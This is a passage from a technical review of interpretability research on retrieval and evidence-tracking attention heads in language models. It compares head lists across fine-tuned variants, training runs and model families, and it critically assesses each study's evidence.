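The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports the idea that the behaviours are unrelated. In a needle test, this kind of head could score well without tracking the needle's content. If the needle were the last line before the question, a line break in the question might attend to the line break at the end of the needle. Removing the head would also disrupt all three behaviours, so a drop in performance wouldn't show which one the task needed.

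Other heads have a more general function than their names suggest. Luger and colleagues examined a head known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, such as an answer option, a sentiment label or the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. Its queries, keys and outputs don't form separate clusters. The researchers' best guess is that it has a single general function, though they aren't fully convinced.

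What a head does isn't always clear from the words it attends to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian organisation to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which suggests that the later head was comparing countries.

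A head could therefore appear on the lists for two prompts because it finds the answer in one and responds to the layout of the other.

### Advantages of attention mass

Attention mass remains useful because it takes only one run of the model per prompt and needs no answer text. LOCOS also takes one run per prompt, but it requires the correct answer and works only on trials that the model gets mostly right. Testing every head by patching is much slower, since a model with 1,024 heads needs about 1,024 extra runs for each example.

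Scoring heads by mass can also help exclude those that look selective by accident. A head that gives the six speakers a total attention of only 0.001, with 0.0009 on the right one, has a selectivity of 0.9 but barely attends to the recording. Gandikota and Bau, who introduced the mass score that Das tested, preferred it to a contrast for this reason.

Heads selected by attention mass often affect the model's output. Removing QRHeads almost eliminated retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, and Das found that steering heads selected by mass worked better than steering a random set in five of six comparisons across audio and vision models. In Gema and colleagues' experiments, the attention contrast did about as much damage as LOCOS, or more, in three of six models.

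These limitations matter little when heads are used to rank passages, as QRHeads are, because a head only has to attend to the right passage and what it writes is irrelevant. They matter more when researchers want to explain how a model reaches its answer. Researchers can use attention to make a shortlist of heads and then test their effects, but the shortlist will omit heads such as the decision heads, which use the evidence without attending to it.

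## Comparisons between related models and training runs

Developers often train an existing model further on longer texts, conversations or images. They also train new models of the same design from scratch. A list of retrieval heads from one model might also apply to these related models. Researchers can check this by comparing the head numbers on each model's list if one model was trained from the other, but they have to match the heads in some other way if the models were trained separately.

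### Why head numbers carry over

A developer who adapts a model copies its weights and then changes them in many small steps. Head 19 of layer 16 in the new model therefore starts as an exact copy of the same head in the old one. Swapping two heads within a layer would not change the model's behaviour, so training does not favour it. A head can still lose its function or take on a new one, and comparing the lists of evidence-tracking heads from the two models measures how often that happens.

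Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, found that matching heads by number worked well even between models fine-tuned on different data. They suggest that chance during pretraining made certain heads in each layer suitable for retrieval, and that fine-tuning then adapted those heads. If so, two models pretrained separately could have equally good retrieval heads with different numbers.

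### Base models and their variants

Wu and colleagues compared base models with the following variants, all from 2023 and early 2024. The last column shows whether the two models have the same number of layers and heads per layer.

| Base model | Variant | Change | Same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | longer texts | yes |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B-64K | larger model, longer texts | no |
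| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | chat training | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | mixture of experts | yes |
| Yi-6B | Yi-6B-200K | longer texts | yes |
| Yi-6B | Yi-34B-200K | larger model, longer texts | no |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | chat training | yes |

The Pearson correlations above 0.8 between the head scores of a base model and its variant come from these pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude from these correlations that later training reuses the heads formed in pretraining. The developers of the two larger models trained them separately from the smaller ones, so they are not really descendants of the base model, and their heads have no natural counterparts in it.

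Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Wu and colleagues presume that its developers made it from Mistral-7B by copying the feed-forward networks, a method called sparse upcycling. The two models' similar head scores support this, since separately trained models would be unlikely to have retrieval heads in the same places.

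A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in one model's scores unexplained by the other's, and it doesn't show how many heads rank near the top in both. Li and colleagues counted the heads shared between the top 5% for text retrieval in each model, for two newer pairs of models. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B shares 46 of its 58 top heads with the text model Qwen3-8B, where about three would be expected by chance. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-12B shares 34 of 39 with its base model.

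The Gemma overlap is less remarkable than it looks because Li and colleagues searched only the layers with global attention, which contain 128 of the model's 768 heads. Two random lists of 39 heads from those 128 would share about 12.

The overlaps are 79% for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues found overlaps of 78% to 89% when they gave one model new questions, so further training may change a list no more than a new sample of questions does. But if both versions of a model answered the same questions, sampling noise would affect both lists in similar ways, and more of the difference would come from the training. Repeating the selection several times within each version would separate the effect of training from sampling noise.

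### Training on longer texts

If retrieval heads form in pretraining, training on longer texts should strengthen existing heads more than it replaces them. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, first on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion tokens in texts of 262,144. They divided the same number of attention parameters among 16, eight or four heads per layer, so models with fewer heads had wider ones, with longer queries and keys. They trained three models of each design and counted the heads with a copying score of at least 0.1. The table shows the averages.

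| Heads per full-attention layer | Retrieval heads before long texts | Retrieval heads after | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Across all nine runs, 51 of the 52 original retrieval heads were still on the list after the second stage, whereas about nine would have remained by chance. The list also gained 14 new heads. This is good evidence that training on longer texts preserves the existing heads, although the models are small and each list has only a few heads.

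A head can also improve without any change to its own weights. Tokui and colleagues repeated the second stage with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head frozen. The average score on RULER, a set of long-text tests, rose by 7.35 points in the models with the widest heads, by 3.97 points in those with eight heads per layer, and not at all in those with 16. Training the attention matrices as well added only about two points in each design. The frozen heads must have benefited from changes elsewhere in the model, for example in the vectors they read. Two models whose retrieval heads have identical weights can therefore differ in how well they retrieve.

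*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on another 200 billion tokens to extend its context limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The number of retrieval heads rose during this training, and so did the average score of the heads that had qualified at the start. So a list made with a fixed threshold would have grown even if every original head had stayed on it.

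The average score of those original heads correlated at 0.90 with the model's later results on RULER questions. Liang and colleagues propose using retrieval heads to monitor training. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. But the needle test itself was less informative in the later stages, because the model's score reached 100% after about 50 billion tokens, while the probability it gave the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion.

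Retrieval heads can also appear late in pretraining. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* counted them at 45 checkpoints (saved versions) from one OLMo-2 training run. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. A model adapted from an early checkpoint would therefore have started with far fewer retrieval heads than one adapted from the final version. According to the paper, the sudden rise may depend on the settings of this run.

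At one later checkpoint, the count dropped to 112 and then recovered. A temporary drop in scores that pushed many heads below the threshold at once seems more likely than a real loss and return of about 200 heads. Comparing the lists of heads as well as the counts would show whether the same heads came back.

### Adding speech and video

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (October 2026) examines a larger change, in which models that took text, or text and images, are adapted to take sound and video as well. It covers 18 models, eight of which are omni-modal, meaning they accept all four kinds of input. The researchers scored heads by calibrated attention from the question to the evidence. They compared adapted models with the models they came from on the same two text tasks, based on LongMemEval and Natural Questions.

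The head rankings hardly changed when vision-language models were adapted into the SALMONN models (Spearman's ρ ≥ 0.97). The other adapted models' rankings also correlated strongly with those of their predecessors. These correlations cover all heads, not just the top ones.

The study does report top-set overlaps between two kinds of evidence within each omni-modal model. The researchers inserted a six-digit number into a long video, as speech or as a banner shown for one second. Between 69% and 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for both, while random lists would have shared fewer than three heads. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.88 to 0.92. In the SALMONN models, changing the form of the evidence therefore altered the ranking more than adapting the whole model did.

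One experiment tested whether the models depend on these heads by removing the top 5% and, as a control, random heads from the same layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top 5% cut accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while removing random heads lowered it only to 96.9%. The other three models tested also lost all ability to retrieve spoken numbers when the top 5% were removed.

In a second test, the researchers removed only the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both speech and banners, 14 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B. They then tested both models on eight benchmarks of documents, images and mathematics. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, removing these heads lowered Qwen's score by 22.3 points more than removing random heads did, and SALMONN's by 12.2 points more. The extra loss was statistically significant on four of the eight benchmarks for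 each model.

The researchers chose which heads to remove by using audio-visual evidence in the adapted models. The results show that the adapted models need those heads, but not that they need the heads inherited from the original text model. A more direct test would select heads in the text model and remove the heads with the same numbers from the omni-modal one. Das's steering experiments on audio models come closest to this test, because they used heads chosen in a text model.

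### Fine-tuning on synthetic data

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on different data, so any differences between the copies came from the fine-tuning. They extended the context windows of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In their main experiments, they trained only the attention heads. They used three tasks: MDQA, where one passage contains the answer; MuSiQue, where the model must combine three facts; and SummHay Citation, where it must name the two documents that support a statement.

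Each task had several synthetic versions of its training data. The facts used either real names or invented four-character ones, and the surrounding text was either varied paragraphs or repeated padding such as "The grass is green." Another version was symbolic and contained no ordinary language. For MuSiQue, the symbolic version was a list of dictionaries in which the model had to follow three links.

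The table shows Llama's results on MuSiQue. The number of shared heads comes from the percentages that Zhao and colleagues report, and the F1 scores are for real MuSiQue questions.

| Training data | Retrieval heads | Shared with real-data heads | Expected by chance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | – | – | 0.45 |
| Real names, padding | 112 | 85 | 14 | 0.41 |
| Real names, varied text | 94 | 76 | 12 | 0.37 |
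| Invented names, padding | 74 | 61 | 9 | 0.34 |
| Symbolic | 100 | 87 | 13 | 0.32 |
| Real questions, fewer relation types | 55 | 53 | 7 | 0.32 |
| Invented names, varied text | 67 | 58 | 8 | 0.29 |

(The paper's text describes the symbolic set as having 74 heads, but its table gives 100 for symbolic data and 74 for invented names with padding.)

Copies of a model fine-tuned on synthetic data mostly have fewer retrieval heads than the copy fine-tuned on real data, and between 76% and 96% of the heads in each smaller set are also in the real-data set. Mistral, however, had more retrieval heads on MuSiQue after training on synthetic data (between 126 and 178) than after training on real data (111).

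Some of these differences may come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues counted every head with a score above zero, so a head could qualify by copying one token of one answer. For MuSiQue, they calculated the scores on only about 40 examples. In Llama, the real-data heads missing from a synthetic set had average scores of 0.04 to 0.05, less than half those of the shared heads. Zhao and colleagues also scored each fine-tuned copy on its own kind of data, so a short list could mean that the symbolic or synthetic test activates fewer heads, regardless of what the model learned. The tables leave out the original model, so they don't show how many of the shared heads already scored above zero before fine-tuning.

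### Necessary but not sufficient

Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning the right retrieval heads is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. To support the claim that it is necessary, they masked the top-scoring heads, which hurt performance more than masking random ones. They also correlated the share of real-data heads found in each copy with that copy's score on the real task. In Llama, the Spearman correlation was 0.75 for MuSiQue and 1.00 for SummHay Citation, but only 0.22 for MDQA.

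The MuSiQue correlation seems to include the copy trained on real data, which has the highest F1 score and, by definition, all of the real-data heads. Without that copy, the correlation calculated from the table is at most about 0.6 across six datasets, which is weak evidence that a copy needs these particular heads.

There is much better evidence that having the heads is not enough for a high score. Training on the symbolic data produced more of the real-data heads than any other alternative in the table, yet the model scored only 0.32. On MDQA, Llama had 76% of the real-data heads and scored 0.80 after training on a restricted set of real questions. When it was trained on invented names in varied text instead, it had 80% of the heads but scored 0.49.

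Zhao and colleagues patched head outputs from the copy trained on real data into the weaker copies to find out what those copies lacked. They compared three groups of equal size: heads on both lists, heads only on the real-data list, and random heads. For the copy trained on symbolic MDQA data, patching the shared heads raised the score from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching the real-data-only heads lowered it to 0.43, and patching random heads raised it to 0.50. The weaker copy had also used the shared heads, but their outputs were less useful for real questions.

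This pattern isn't consistent. Patching the shared heads worked better than both alternatives in 11 of the 17 comparisons for Llama. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the feed-forward networks as well, the real-data-only heads gave the best result in seven cases and the shared heads in six. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes what earlier parts of the model pass to the heads. That would fit Tokui and colleagues' frozen-attention experiment, in which retrieval improved although the heads' weights stayed the same.

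The definition of evidence affected the lists of heads more than the training data did. For SummHay Citation, Zhao and colleagues scored heads on finding the number of the right document and, separately, on finding the supporting text inside it. Within the same copy of Llama, the cosine similarity between these two sets of scores was 0.08, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The similarity was 0.84 between the copies trained on MDQA and MuSiQue, both scored on copying answers.

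### Different random starts

All of the comparisons so far involve models with a common ancestor. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead compared models of the same design trained from different random weights. They trained 50 models for each of 26 configurations with two to 12 layers, except the 12-layer ones, for which they trained five each. The largest models had 124 million parameters.

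The researchers matched heads by their attention patterns instead of their numbers. For each head, they recorded its complete table of attention weights on 100 short prompts. They compared it with every head in the same layer of another model, using the cosine similarity of the two tables, and kept the best match. With *N* models, the stability of head *h* in model *m* is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\max_{h'}\left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A^m_h(p),A^n_{h'}(p)\right)\right]$$

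Here *P* is the set of prompts, and *A*(*p*) is a head's table of attention weights on prompt *p*. Heads with nearly the same pattern score close to 1 wherever they are in the layer. Two heads can have the same best match, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every head has its own counterpart.

In an eight-layer model, the average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deeper models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew as models got deeper. When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, scores rose slightly but the pattern remained. Heads from the middle layers were more likely than others to have their best match in a neighbouring layer.

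Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are the least similar to other heads in the same layer, and that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. The first finding may partly explain this instability, because a head in a layer of similar heads has many possible good matches, while a distinctive head has only one. The high scores in the early and late layers may therefore reflect similarity among heads as well as reliable learning.

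The evidence on whether query weights are related to stability is mixed. The correlation was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two 12-layer configurations but ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer ones. The two-layer models provide no evidence either way, because a correlation calculated from two layers is always 1 or −1.

To see whether limiting the weights would help, the researchers trained matching models with AdamW instead of Adam. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks, and it barely changed the quality of their predictions. The middle layers were still the least stable. The AdamW models had smaller activations, which fits the explanation that large weights cause instability, but weight decay could have worked in another way.

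The combined vectors that the layers pass on scored as more similar between models than the individual heads did, so models might divide the same work among their heads differently. However, Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for these vectors, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### Evidence-tracking heads across random starts

In models such as Llama and Mistral, many of the heads that track planted evidence are in the middle layers. If the results of Bali and colleagues extend to larger models, a second training run might produce different evidence-tracking heads, or spread the same function over different layers. Unstable heads can still be important. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, the less stable ones tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

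But they didn't select heads by planted evidence, and overall similarity can miss the difference between a head that attends to the evidence and one that doesn't. Suppose one head puts 0.90 of its attention on the first token, 0.08 on the needle and 0.02 on an unrelated word. Another puts 0.90 on the first token, nothing on the needle and 0.10 on the unrelated word. Their cosine similarity is 0.99. Two heads that both attend to the needle may also score low if they attend differently to the rest of the text.

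The prompts were also short, and stability fell sharply when the researchers lengthened them from five to 50 words. This result doesn't show how heads would compare on a needle test with thousands of tokens, where only a small part of each attention table concerns the evidence.

A direct test would select evidence-tracking heads separately in several training runs, then check whether each head's closest match in the other runs also tracks evidence and whether removing it causes the same failures. The test would have to allow for differences in ability between runs. In the 16-head design of Tokui and colleagues, RULER scores averaged 31.25, with a standard deviation of 7.75 between runs. Tokui and colleagues identified the retrieval heads in all three runs of each design, but matched them only between stages of the same run.

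## Comparisons between model families

Model families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen come from separate training runs, usually on different data, so their head numbers don't correspond. However, similar mechanisms may form at similar depths in different models, as Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. If head 19 of layer 16 tracks evidence in one model, that is some reason to search all the heads in the middle layers of another.

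Wu and colleagues attribute the correlations below 0.1 between families to different pretraining recipes. But matching heads by number could give a correlation that low even if the families had equivalent heads in the same layers. Suppose two models each have 32 layers of 32 heads, and 40 of each model's heads are retrieval heads, four in each of the same ten layers. All 40 have the same score, and every other head scores zero. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so on average only five of the 40 would match by number, and the correlation would be about 0.09. The low correlation therefore shows that head numbers don't carry over between families, but it doesn't show that one family lacks the function.

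### Repeating a search and reusing a list

A researcher who has found retrieval heads in Llama can reuse the list in Mistral or repeat the search there. In the example above, a reused list of 40 heads would include only five of the second model's retrieval heads, so removing all 40 would be much like removing random heads from the right layers. Wu and colleagues' correlation is evidence against reusing lists between families. Later researchers searched each model separately, so they tested whether the search works in a new family but not whether a list can be reused.

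Researchers who search each model separately still need a way to decide whether the heads they find are equivalent. Trott proposes comparing what the heads do, when they appear in training, which layers they are in, how they connect to other parts of the model, and how their weights are arranged.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott compared heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. The heads appeared at similar points in training across runs. Timing was fairly consistent across sizes too, although the heads appeared earlier and developed faster in larger models. Trott measured where the heads attended but did not test their effects. All the models came from one family, so the results don't show whether the timing would match in another.

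Researchers have mostly compared models by whether they have heads that track evidence, what share of all heads these make up, how deep in the model they are, and which tasks fail without them. Some selection rules return heads in any model, so establishing that such heads exist also requires showing that they affect the model's performance. Gema and colleagues showed this for the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* adds four vision-language models, which had to find the part of an image that a phrase describes. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect.

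### Number and depth

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Cengizhan Bayram compares the number of retrieval heads in four models, using the same texts for each. He hid a random five-character passphrase in extracts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens from old books. He counted a head as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight at the answer position fell on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the tests. Unlike Wu and colleagues' copying score, this rule doesn't require the head to attend to the exact token that the model writes.

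| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |

The shares are close to the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found in other models, but this agreement depends on the threshold and the model version. The released OLMo-2 model has far fewer retrieval heads than the 300 or more in most of its late pretraining checkpoints. That gap is larger than the gap between any two models in the table. Additional training or different search settings could explain it.

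Shared keys and values don't seem to explain Qwen2.5-7B's higher proportion of retrieval heads. Each group of seven heads shares one set, which could make the whole group look like retrieval heads at once, but the groups that contained any retrieval heads had only 2.1 on average.

The depth at which these heads occur also seems to differ between families. Using the same selection rule, Wu, Qu and colleagues found expert heads mainly in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral but deeper in Qwen. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise found high-scoring retrieval heads almost exclusively in the second half of the layers in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, one for coding and one for reasoning. Two versions of one design are not enough to establish the paper's suggestion that specialised heads are a general property of pretrained models.

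Comparisons of head depth between model families are most useful within a single study. Heads selected on longer texts can come from deeper layers of the same model, so if two studies use different text lengths, that alone might explain a difference in depth.

### Rotary position embeddings

The RoPE base in the table is a setting for rotary position embeddings, which most current language models use to represent the order of tokens. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, as well as on their content. With *d* entries per head and a base of *θ*, pair *i* turns by this angle, in radians, for every token:

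$$\theta^{-2i/d}$$

The first pair completes a turn about every six tokens. In LLaMA-2, the last pair takes about 54,000 tokens. Developers often raise the base to adapt a model to longer texts, because a higher base slows the rotation of every pair except the first.

Bayram tested whether a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. The model with the smallest base had the fewest retrieval heads, the opposite of what we would expect if it did. But the models also differ in training data, tokenizers and, in some cases, attention layer design. OLMo-2 has nearly twice as many retrieval heads as LLaMA-3.1 despite having the same base, so other differences must matter too.

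In a second experiment, Bayram tested which rotated entries the heads depend on by setting some of them to zero in the top 30 retrieval heads and running needle tests at 4,096 tokens. In OLMo-2, zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 entries lowered accuracy from 100% to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random entries lowered it only to 98%. Zeroing the slowest 16 lowered accuracy to 88.5% in OLMo-2 and 31% in Qwen2.5-7B.

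The comparison between Qwen and OLMo-2 is uneven because 30 heads are a larger share of Qwen's retrieval heads. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points when Bayram altered 31% of the retrieval heads, but by 69 points when he altered all of them. Someone who tested only the top 30 might have concluded that Mistral works differently. Bayram therefore also altered half of the retrieval heads in each of five models, removing the slowest eighth of their entries.

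| Model | Fall in accuracy, retrieval heads altered | Fall in accuracy, control heads altered |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.5 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 points | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.5 points | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 points | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 points | 100 points |

The retrieval heads depended on slow entries in all five models, but altering Mistral's control heads did far more damage. Bayram attributes this to his selection rule. He reselected Mistral's heads with a stricter score, which measured attention to the needle as the model wrote its answer. Altering these heads lowered accuracy by 100 points, and altering the controls had no effect. If his explanation is right, the first list for Mistral left out many heads that mattered, and some of them ended up among the controls.

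The two scores also gave different lists of heads in other models. The lists shared about 36% of their heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 64% in OLMo-2. Researchers who compare families therefore need to use the same score throughout.

Bayram suggests that the slow entries matter because they represent positions over long distances. That seems unlikely for OLMo-2 at the length he tested. Its eight slowest pairs (the 16 entries) rotate by at most about 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so they contain very little information about where the needle is. They may instead let a head compare the content of two tokens at any distance.

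Bayram also measured the average size of the query weights that feed each head, and the results differed between families. Retrieval heads had smaller weights than other heads in Qwen2.5-7B (by 0.49 standard deviations) but larger ones in OLMo-2 (by 0.50), and there was no statistically significant difference in either Llama model. Weight size would therefore be a poor way to recognise retrieval heads in a new family.

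### Search agents

Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *QRAE*, repeated a search for evidence-tracking heads in five models used as search agents, which look up information over several steps before they answer. An agent accumulates many search results and doesn't need most of them, so the researchers wanted to use the model's own attention to decide which to keep.

For each model, the researchers took 100 search histories on HotpotQA questions and measured the attention from the question's last token to the words of the correct answer in the retrieved text. They kept the two to five heads with the most attention on those words and called them evidence-assessment heads. The same two heads of DeepDiver-7B also scored highest on two other datasets, which supports reusing a list of heads on new data within the same model.

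To rate a search result, the researchers ran the model with and without the question and found where the question increased a head's attention. A result scored high if the increase was spread over many of its tokens, because they assumed that real evidence usually involves several words and an accidental match only one. In DeepDiver, this scoring method worked better than adding up the increases.

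The table shows how well the scores identified relevant results in sets of five. The third column is the probability that a relevant result scores higher than an irrelevant one (50% by chance). The last column is the share of relevant results that would remain if the agent kept only the top-scoring result in each set (20% by chance).

| Model | Selected heads (layer, head) | Relevant result scores higher | Relevant results kept |
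|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher-4B | (20,15), (18,15) | 76.6% | 48.3% |
| DeepDiver-7B | (18,22), (17,0) | 83.2% | 54.6% |
| WebSeer-14B | (36,21), (47,33) | 84.1% | 53.9% |
| OpenResearcher-30B | (26,9), (26,25), (19,18) | 90.3% | 74.1% |
| OpenPangu-2.0-Flash-92B | (45,36), (39,24), (39,30), (39,32), (36,41) | 92.5% | 83.8% |

The method found useful heads in all five models, although no head number appears on two lists. DeepDiver and OpenPangu-2.0-Flash both come from openPangu, so the five models aren't all independent. The comparison doesn't include random heads, so it doesn't show how much better the selected heads are than random ones. Many heads in the larger models might rank results well.

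Better ranking didn't always lead to more correct answers. On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, keeping only selected results raised DeepDiver's success rate from 13.8% to 17.2%. The success rates of OpenResearcher (53.2% to 53.0%) and OpenPangu (54.9% to 55.3%) barely changed, but they processed 27% and 39% fewer tokens, respectively, so the heads mainly helped those two models by saving computation.

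The search also works in OpenResearcher, a hybrid model where only the attention layers can be searched because the Mamba layers have no attention heads. A hybrid may need very few of its heads for retrieval. *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* reports that RecurrentGemma-2B failed a needle test with all its attention heads off, but retrieved almost as well with two of its ten heads active as with all ten.

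### Company filings

Models whose heads can't be matched might still fail at the same tasks when researchers remove those heads. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, using 10-K filings, the annual reports that US public companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They built eight tasks that involved extracting a fact from a filing, and used three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters.

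One study ranked the query-focused retrieval heads for each task in each model. It then removed each task's top heads in turn and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within each model, removing the heads for one task also lowered accuracy on many of the other tasks. This suggests that the tasks share a pool of heads, and that a list of heads selected on one kind of fact is useful for other kinds in the same model.

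The researchers then compared the pattern of damage between models. They checked whether a task whose heads did a lot of damage in one model also had damaging heads in another, and whether the same tasks lost the most accuracy. They measured agreement with R², the square of the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in one model's results that the other model's results account for.

| What the researchers compared | R² between models | Size of the correlation |
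|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing each task's heads | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.39 |
| Accuracy that each task loses | 0.18 to 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.77 |

The first comparison controls for the number of heads removed. Anand and colleagues conclude that different models use different sets of heads to extract facts, but that the same tasks are vulnerable across models.

The low figures in the first row are weak evidence that the populations differ in function. If the eight tasks in a model use mostly the same heads, removing any task's heads will do about the same damage. If the average loss were between 40 and 44 points whichever task's heads were removed, the order of the eight tasks would depend largely on chance, and another model would be unlikely to reproduce it even if its heads worked exactly the same way.

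The evidence that models share vulnerable tasks is better, but it covers only eight tasks. If each R² compares eight task averages, it has to exceed about 0.50 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The top of the second range exceeds that threshold but the bottom doesn't, and 0.18 is hardly different from 0.15.

Some tasks may also be easier to disrupt, however the model is damaged. A slightly damaged model will fail more often at giving a nine-digit amount than at answering yes or no. The same tasks could therefore be vulnerable in all three models even if their retrieval heads aren't similar. One way to test this is to remove enough random heads to do the same average damage, then compare the losses on each task.

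Anand and colleagues also used activation patching to check that the heads carried information about the answer. Restoring the heads' outputs from an undamaged run recovered between a substantial part and nearly all of the answer's lost log-probability. Restoring the outputs of the lowest-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers didn't. Restoring every removed head at every position would undo the removal, so the result is most informative if they restored only some of the heads or positions.

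When heads that recognise a task from examples in the prompt are removed, the tasks most affected are again only partly the same across model families. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) selected the top 3% of these heads in each model on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Removing them from three Llama models cut accuracy to nearly zero on three other datasets, including another set of film reviews, but reduced it less on two more. Two Qwen models showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Yi-34B, the other film-review dataset was not among those that lost the most accuracy, although it is the closest match to SST-2.

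### Distracting facts

Models can also share a pattern in how their heads divide between general and specialised functions. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when those words don't answer the question. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word, although "Beijing" is correct.

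The researchers looked for heads whose removal restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They used an optimisation method that learned which heads to switch off, rather than scoring attention, and kept the top 80. They did this for each of 19 relations, such as capital cities and the colours of objects, for each of four groups of similar relations, and for a mixture of all the relations. If each relation had its own mechanism, heads found on one should have little effect on the others.

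The main experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the searches were then repeated on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table's first three rows show how well heads found on one relation reduced the distraction on others, compared with a relation from a different group. The remaining rows compare the 80 heads from the mixed search with those from narrower searches.

| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
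|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a relation from a different group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect on another relation from the same group | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Effect on the same relation | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.61 |
| Mixed-search heads found for at least one relation | 75 | 79 | 79 |
| Mixed-search heads also found for a group, on average | 40.25 | 40.75 | 46.25 |
| Expected by chance for a group | 6.25 | 6.25 | 8.16 |

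In all three models, the heads worked best on the relation used to find them, but they also worked on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds some general heads and some that are more specific to the relation. Finding this pattern in three families is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to Llama.

Chance alone could account for most of the 79 heads found again in Mistral and Qwen. Nineteen random lists of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the 80 mixed-search heads in Mistral and 70 in Qwen. The overlap with the group lists is more convincing, because it is more than five times the chance level in every model. Some of that overlap probably comes from the data, though, since the mixed search used examples from all four groups.

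Zheng and Shi searched each model from scratch, so their replication supports repeating the procedure in a new family but isn't evidence for reusing the list of Llama heads. The heads they found make a model repeat an irrelevant fact. Some of these heads may also copy relevant facts, but they didn't compare their lists with retrieval heads in any of the three models.
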